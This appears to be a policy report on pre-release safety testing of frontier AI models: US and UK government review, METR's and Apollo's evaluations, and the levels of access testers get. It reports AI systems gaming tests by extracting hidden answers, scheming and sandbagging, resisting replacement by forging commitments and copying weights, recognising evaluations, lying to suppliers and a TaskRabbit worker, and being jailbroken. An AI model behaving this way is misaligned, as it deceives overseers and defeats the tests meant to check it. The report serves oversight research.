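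Two limits on the framework's scope matter for safety. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the framework would apparently not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful with dangerous biology. Officials also told companies in August that they would review only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying code private, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, which summarizes a press report based on anonymous sources. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) credits Axios with the same information. The order doesn't distinguish between closed and open models. Leaving out models with published weights is an odd choice on safety grounds, since developers can't withdraw them once they are released.

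### How voluntary the framework is

On paper, developers can ignore the testing framework, because the order's section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But in the weeks after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it had other ways to influence a release.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that in June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls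 this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after working closely with officials. Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations early access to the companies' most sensitive models. The government must now approve both programmes' partner lists, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

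Documents from a later lawsuit support part of CNBC's account. Government lawyers listed 28 emails and letters, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that told AI companies which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated more than a month before the framework was finished. The list doesn't show what would happen to a company that went ahead without clearance.

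*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Mondaq analysis more cautiously suggests that taking part may become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That seems a reasonable reading of the incentives after the export controls in June. If a developer refused to take part and released a covered model anyway, the government's response would help show how voluntary the framework is, but outsiders might not notice the refusal, since they know neither the threshold nor the list of participants.

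### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from several companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to Washington to go over the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House did not plan to publish the text and would show it only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to Axios' questions about this. The issue became a diplomatic problem seven weeks later.

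Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

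The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A few days later the government released 132 pages in response to the request, but blacked out almost everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

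On 30 October the government refused to release the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and the attached list of documents, reports that the 30 withheld records total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order that the government cited as the record on its legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. As of early November, the public knew the framework's title, date and length, and what the June order had said it should contain.

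The government's reasons for keeping the framework secret have changed slightly. In August, when Axios noted that the order did not classify the framework, an official replied that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it just because it was unclassified. In October, the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information and warned of "grave damage". Either officials classified the text after August or the first answer was imprecise.

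Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because developers who saw them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn what the government worries about. The same argument applies less clearly to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or who may become a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classified tests but objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that research centres with security clearance, funded by the government rather than by developers, check the assessments. An extra check would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

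*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that Trump brought technology executives together at the end of September to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. It is unclear how this public framework relates to the secret one from August.

### The pause on CAISI's public reports

CAISI lost influence during the same months. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees. The reported instruction covered publishing and did not forbid testing.

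The centre also kept losing its leaders. Chris Fall, its director, resigned in July after three months, and the Department of Commerce confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter to the department on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Collin Burns, another head of the centre. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese AI models manipulate content. He argued that the centre needed a permanent director while Chinese models were advancing quickly.

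The pause made UK AISI more important to people outside government. In 2024 the British and American institutes had published their results together. If CAISI now tested a model and did not publish the findings, any public government evaluation would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from UK AISI. Its April evaluation of the Mythos preview, for example, reported that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

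### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved members of Project Glasswing without first giving it to UK AISI. The announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model. On 9 September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called it the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* makes the broader claim that no developer had ever withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch. Both claims conflict with the reported release of Claude 3 in 2024 without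 a British test. Mythos 5.1 is better described as the first known break in the practice of pre-release British testing that Anthropic had followed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that no country could deal with these risks alone. The spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American AI companies were turning protectionist to fall in line with the Trump administration.

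People outside government drew different lessons. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected similar cases to follow. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thought the problem was relying on companies to volunteer, and wanted governments to make testing mandatory.

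On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had earlier asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The White House expected to go first "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

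The security argument makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, so a government may want time to repair its own systems before others get copies or access. But UK AISI is a small group of government testers in an allied country, and it had already handled the Mythos preview in April. The claim about a standing policy is also doubtful, at least over any long period, because it does not fit the joint tests of 2024.

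On 25 September, a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That count may be too high, because the request concerned future models and Mythos 5.1 is the only model named in reports as withheld.

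It is still uncertain whether the White House request caused the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and the company's reference to working with the government on access suggests the same. But Anthropic has not explained the decision, and the reports don't date the original request. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, which complicates this explanation. The Americans may have already finished testing Astra, or the request to OpenAI may have come afterwards.

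On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British government was meanwhile preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to the same Telegraph reporting (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

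On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

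### Two governments and one testing window

UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The September request showed that goodwill may not be enough. The White House had no authority over UK AISI, but it only had to ask two American companies, one of which had lost the use of its newest models to export controls three months earlier. Britain had no contract or law it could use to oppose the request, so it had to lobby the White House.

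Who tests first affects how much time each government has before release. Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model in 30 days. If both institutes start on the first day, each gets 30 days. If Britain has to wait for a 20-day American review, it gets ten. If the review takes all 30 days allowed under the order, Britain gets none unless the developer postpones the release, which costs money and may let a competitor release first. An official in Washington can then truthfully say that Britain is free to test the model after the American review, even though British testers have no time left before release.

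Releasing a model in stages could ease the problem. If trusted partners get a model several weeks before the public, UK AISI could test it during those weeks. Its findings might still change the public version, though they would come too late for the partners already using the model. Such testing would also depend on whether the White House gives foreign institutes access at that stage. Europe's experience is not encouraging. When ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, started testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

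An American review would not fully replace the missing British one, because UK AISI examines other risks besides hacking. In August, for instance, its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the lab.

The October reversal restored permission to share models, but nobody has published terms that would prevent the same problem from recurring. The reports do not mention a minimum period for British tests, or whether the two governments now test at the same time. It is also unclear which models released since October, if any, UK AISI tested before release. Narayan named none when he announced that access would continue. The only recent test the government cited by name during the dispute, of GPT-6 Astra, took place before Politico revealed the White House request.

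## METR, Apollo and other private testers: which developers let them in, and when

Private evaluators tested unreleased models before any government institute existed, but fewer companies have given access to them than to government institutes. On the public evidence, only OpenAI and Anthropic have given both METR and Apollo Research access to models before release. Meta has worked with Apollo on one model, and the evidence for Google DeepMind and xAI is limited.

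Most of that evidence comes from two lists. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes 15 dated reports on models. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* has 16 entries: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

Both lists give publication dates, which don't always show whether a test came before release. If a report came out on the day of a release, the testing must have happened earlier. A report published weeks later could describe a test done before or after the release, so the table below lists the timing as unclear unless other evidence shows it.

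| Developer | First METR test | First Apollo test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023: before release | GPT-4o, August 2024: after the first launch; o1-preview, September 2024: before release |
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude, March 2023: before release | Claude Opus 4, May 2025: before release |
| Meta | None listed | Muse Spark, May 2026: timing unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 2025: timing unclear | None listed |
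| xAI | Grok 4, 2025: timing unclear | None listed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | None listed | None listed |

### METR's tests

METR described its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that did not amount to meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements left it with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a release. METR also worried about "safety-washing", in which a company looks safer than it is because a respected tester's name is attached to its model. It wanted to correct the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public if something was badly wrong.

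In an online discussion about Anthropic, a METR representative said that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of competent testers. The representative thought this was especially true of work that takes little of METR's time, such as commenting on a company's test plans or placing an observer inside the company. The representative also accepted that METR was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading developer.

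Later events fit that view fairly well. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, yet its published partnership reports still covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. But by then METR had put much of its effort into reviewing companies' overall risk reports instead of testing one model at a time, so this doesn't prove the view.

METR's next listed test with OpenAI after GPT-4 was of GPT-4o. OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo only after launching the text version on 13 May 2024, so their results could not affect that launch. The findings came out in August. METR ran a simple agent built on GPT-4o through 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared its performance with that of people given different amounts of time.

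OpenAI gave METR earlier access to its next major model, o1-preview. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got the model on 3 September 2024 and finished its evaluation on 9 September, three days before the launch. The compilation quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but Claude drafted it and a person only spot-checked it, so its dates warrant a little caution.

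From 2025, OpenAI regularly let METR test its models before release. METR received an early checkpoint (a saved version from some point in training) of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release that February. In April, it published its findings on o3 and o4-mini on the day they were released, and remarked on how little time it had. It received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. METR (2025) confirmed in a progress report that it had also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November.

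METR's tests of Anthropic's models are harder to date. METR published reports on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, four months after that model's release, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in January 2025. Its report on Claude 3.7 came out in April 2025, after the model's release in February. miclchen counts the Claude 3.7 test as done before release. That's plausible, but in the sentence miclchen quotes, METR says only that most of the work took a single week, not which week it was.

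METR then listed no partnership report on a Claude model until Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In between, it did other work on Anthropic's models, including evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. METR (2025) mentions those evaluations, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, in its progress report for June to August 2025, but does not say whether it had access to any of these models before their public release.

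The Google and xAI entries in the table rest on that progress report. xAI probably cooperated actively, because METR names it, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company that has given METR access. The one older sign of outside testing at Google is a statement in its Gemini 1.5 Pro report that unnamed external groups had a February 2024 checkpoint "for a number of weeks". Some or all of those groups may have been public bodies.

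### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the dangers of AI systems automating AI research or copying themselves beyond anyone's control.

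Seven months later, this method gave no usable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating by the model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in early submissions to reveal what the secret tests would check.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

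METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. This was a reasonable way to fill the gap, but it meant that METR's judgement relied in part on OpenAI's own numbers.

METR found the bad behaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed incidents while monitoring the model's use inside the company and had told METR about them. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice something worse, too. It also said that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to hide them. METR also restated its earlier warning, saying the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" because OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions.

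METR published this summary on 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Most of METR's earlier partnership reports came out on release day or later.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which also names a second evaluator, Frontier Design. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model's aims and behaviour match what Anthropic intends) or check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

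### Apollo's tests

Apollo's list has fewer gaps than METR's, at least for OpenAI. After GPT-4o, it includes o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024), o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). METR has no report on four of these models, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

Apollo's findings became more serious as the models improved, though not with every release. In 2024 it thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, because the model was poor at reasoning about itself and others when it had to act. A month later, o1-preview sometimes pretended to be aligned during tests and altered task data to make its actions look acceptable. GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini then scored lower than o1. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and beat the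 human baselines. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

Anthropic first appears on the list in May 2025, nine months after OpenAI, with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed that September and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The list continues until July but includes no later Claude model.

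Meta's only entry on the list is Muse Spark, dated 26 May 2026, the month after the model's launch. Apollo describes its work as pre-deployment evaluation, so it may have tested Muse Spark before the launch and published later, but the list doesn't show whether it did. Either way, Meta gave a private tester access while it still had no agreement to share models with the US government.

### Claude Opus 4: Apollo advises against deployment

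Anthropic asked Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and related behaviour, to reduce the risk of blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo placed the model in made-up situations where scheming would help it reach a goal. In one version, Apollo told the model to pursue the goal above everything else. In another, it gave the model a goal without that instruction, and in a few tests it gave no goal.

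Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied. It schemed more proactively than earlier models and sometimes kept lying when testers asked follow-up questions. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when it learned that a high score would lead to its removal from use.

One transcript concerned a fictional farming company, AgriLife Industries. The model had a goal of promoting animal welfare and faced replacement by another system. It wrote a fake "legally binding" ten-year commitment on behalf of the company and listed regulators and shareholders as signatories. It also drafted a false press release, hid copies of what it took to be its own model file, and wrote programs intended to restore its preferred rules after it was replaced. The plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting, because the model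 had misconfigured part of it.

Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable of causing a catastrophe. But when deception was useful, the snapshot schemed and deceived at such high rates that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. The released model was a later version than the snapshot Apollo had tested. Anthropic agreed that Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen in that snapshot, and called the increase in this behaviour over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed most of the problem to a severe fault, which it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests, that made the snapshot far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It also pointed out that many of Apollo's instructions told the model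 to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that some details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., were obviously artificial.

The lack of results from Apollo's tests on the final model weakened Anthropic's answer. Anthropic relied on similar tests of its own and judged from them that the model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models". It also didn't address the advice about internal use.

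The Axios article *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported Apollo's recommendation the day after the release and correctly said that it applied to an early version of the model. Apollo later wrote that people had sometimes misunderstood the statement.

With Anthropic's permission, Apollo then compared the released model with the snapshot. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that the released model schemed about half as often when the instructions didn't push it towards a goal, with no significant change when they did. Even the lower rate was higher than that of any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested. So Anthropic was right that further training had helped, but "roughly in line" looks a little generous if the comparison is with Anthropic's other models.

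Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or overly cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model or what protections the company planned to add, and it found it hard to predict real behaviour from artificial scenarios. It offered a more careful version of the advice, warning that everyday users would probably encounter some deception and recommending that Anthropic investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. Anthropic did something close to this, at least in part, before the public release, though Apollo's revised advice also covered internal use.

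The episode was a better check on the developer than most. Apollo reported a result that was bad for its client, Anthropic published it, and the version released to the public schemed less. But Anthropic had already seen much of the same behaviour itself, so it's hard to tell how much difference the outside test made.

### Claude Opus 4.6: Apollo gives no assessment

In its Opus 4 comparison, Apollo found few signs of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models noticed a test and acted on that in less than 1% of cases. Evaluation awareness undermines a test's results, since a model that recognises the test may behave well only for that reason. Apollo expected the problem to grow, and in September 2025 it reported strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging.

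Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no severe misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn very little from good behaviour under those conditions. Learning more would have required substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time.

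Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed to state in the system card that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Anthropic also acknowledged there that the work had not produced conclusive results, and said it still wanted outside partners to help with the problem.

Other testers did report findings on the same model. UK AISI spent three working days on an early snapshot and found no case of the model sabotaging safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. Apollo used different scenarios, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict this. When UK AISI showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor, even though it had mentioned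 tests less often in UK AISI's scenarios. UK AISI warned that this complicated its results.

In March, METR (2026) raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

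Anthropic released the model without the evidence Apollo had been asked to provide, as one online critic pointed out. The critic also complained that Anthropic had treated Apollo's withdrawal as a minor detail when it should have been a warning. That's partly unfair, because Anthropic gave the withdrawal its own section and opened by admitting that the work was inconclusive. More time would have helped, but Apollo would also have needed tests that the model couldn't recognise, and nobody had a reliable way to design them. Three months later, Apollo reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen.

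### Four flagship models in mid-2026

By the middle of 2026, the known testers of the leading companies' models looked quite different.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the most private testers on record. Apollo tested it for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio ran biology and biosecurity tests on two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, before the model's release later that month. Apollo is the only private tester on record for Meta's Muse Spark, and it may have tested the model after launch. Neither METR nor Apollo lists a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it is unclear whether other private firms tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. UK AISI tested snapshots of Opus 4.7 before release for sabotage of safety research, as it had with Opus 4.6.

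A simple count would misleadingly put OpenAI first and Anthropic level with Google. METR had spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and it was reviewing Anthropic's wider risk reports. None of that work is listed under Opus 4.7. The lists are also incomplete. METR's, for example, omits its evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4.

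An organisation can be counted as a tester without having reported a finding. Apollo, for example, examined Claude Opus 4.6 but asked readers to draw no conclusion from its work. Some testers are also less independent than others. The Microsoft AI Red Team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

Most testers look at only one kind of danger, so even several testers can leave a large gap in what gets tested. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 and METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 do not show whether either model deceives its users. To find out whether outsiders checked for a particular risk, a reader has to look at what each of them tested.

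Still, extra testers sometimes find things that nobody asked them to look for. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business, mainly to measure its ability. The model set a record for profit, but it also proposed price-fixing to its competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise profits, which probably encouraged this behaviour. Anthropic included the results in its system card and warned developers to be careful about giving the model such single-minded instructions.

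By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that had let private testers in most often, were also bringing them inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argued that these agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

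## How deep the access goes: from the public version to internal documents

Testers can get different levels of access, which a list of testers doesn't show. One may get the model as a customer would, with every refusal and filter in place, while another may get the same model with those protections removed, along with documents on how the protections work.

The model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the tester's software sends it text and receives answers through a connection called an API. Access gets deeper as the developer removes protections, shows more of the model's workings, or lets the tester change the model.

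### Six levels of access

An evaluator with only the public version works under the same conditions as a customer. That is the right way to test what an ordinary user can get out of the product, and it can expose weak safeguards. In 2024, for example, US AISI got past the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly with jailbreaks that were already public. But when a product gives no answer, the tester often can't tell whether a filter blocked the answer, the model refused, or the model didn't know.

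Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. With the filters off, a tester can see what the model does by itself, and so how much depends on the filters working. Google DeepMind gave outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro a version with the filters for their own field turned off, so a hacking specialist could see whether the model itself would help with an attack.

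The model may still refuse dangerous requests, because developers also train it to do so. A helpful-only model answers them all. OpenAI gave one to a panel of experts when assessing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios with the model from start to finish, and scored how much its guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. If the model had refused at the first step, they could not have tested the later ones.

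Chain-of-thought access lets a tester read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which matters because a harmless answer can follow from harmful reasoning. When GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, ARC knew the lie was deliberate because it had asked the model to reason out loud. OpenAI has since given several organisations direct access to its models' reasoning so they could look for scheming or deliberate underperformance on tests. The reasoning text isn't a perfect record, though. Research has found that language models often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them.

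By fine-tuning a model, or training it further, evaluators can test what a determined attacker could do with a stolen or published copy. That may be more than the developer's own helpful-only version can do. In several experiments, researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning at full scale is expensive, so OpenAI had outsiders review its own fine-tuning of gpt-oss instead of having them repeat it.

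The deepest level is access to the model's weights and activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and they can contain information that never appears in the answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model slants its answers to suit each user's politics. Through an API, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for a slant. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations without a visible slant.

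These levels don't always build on one another. For example, a developer can let a tester read the reasoning of a model that still has all its refusals. UK AISI had access to the full chain of thought when it tested an unreleased checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment, and it also tested the model with reasoning switched off.

### Information about the model

Access to documents is separate from access to the model. A developer can share many documents about a model while letting evaluators test only the public version, or give deeper access to the model while sharing few documents. Useful material includes the training data, the results of internal tests, the design of the safeguards, and the rules on what the model may answer.

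Some problems are visible only in the training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked, which they could hardly have established by asking a model questions. Internal test results let outsiders skip what the developer has already covered and look for gaps. Testers also need the developer's rules to know what counts as a failure. When a model answers a question about a virus, the answer may be a serious lapse or something the developer deliberately allows.

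### What the companies say they granted

The best comparison between developers comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. FLI grades AI companies on safety and publishes the grades with its evidence. It also sends each company a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record, including questions about outside testing of the company's most capable public model.

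In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), the Future of Life Institute asks for the highest level of access that any outside evaluator had before release, with five possible answers: the standard API with its usual filters, the API with filters disabled, a helpful-only or base model, fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to activations or weights. (A base model hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.) The list omits chain-of-thought access, and the questions on outside testing don't cover documents.

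The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covered seven companies and printed survey answers from three: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that later became Z.ai. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition. They were apparently Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, judging by the answers the institute reproduced. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Meta answered the survey for that edition, but xAI did not.

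| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only (o3) | Helpful-only (GPT-5) | Helpful-only, plus chain of thought for testers who need it (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Filters off (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Filters off (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | No answer | No level given (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | No level given (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Meta | No answer | No answer | Helpful-only (Muse Spark) |
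| xAI | No outside testing (Grok 3) | Helpful-only (Grok 4) | No answer |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | Filters off (GLM-4 Plus) | Helpful-only (GLM-4.6) | No outside testing (GLM-5) |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral gave no answers in any edition that covered them.

No company reported letting an outsider fine-tune a model before release or look at its weights or activations. The deepest access they reported giving was to a helpful-only model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as FLI summarizes it, companies that sign should give evaluators deeper access, which can include activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest protections. Some of the companies that share least before release have given outsiders the deepest access afterwards. DeepSeek, for example, has published the full weights of its leading models, so anyone can fine-tune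 them or study their activations, but by then it's too late to change the release.

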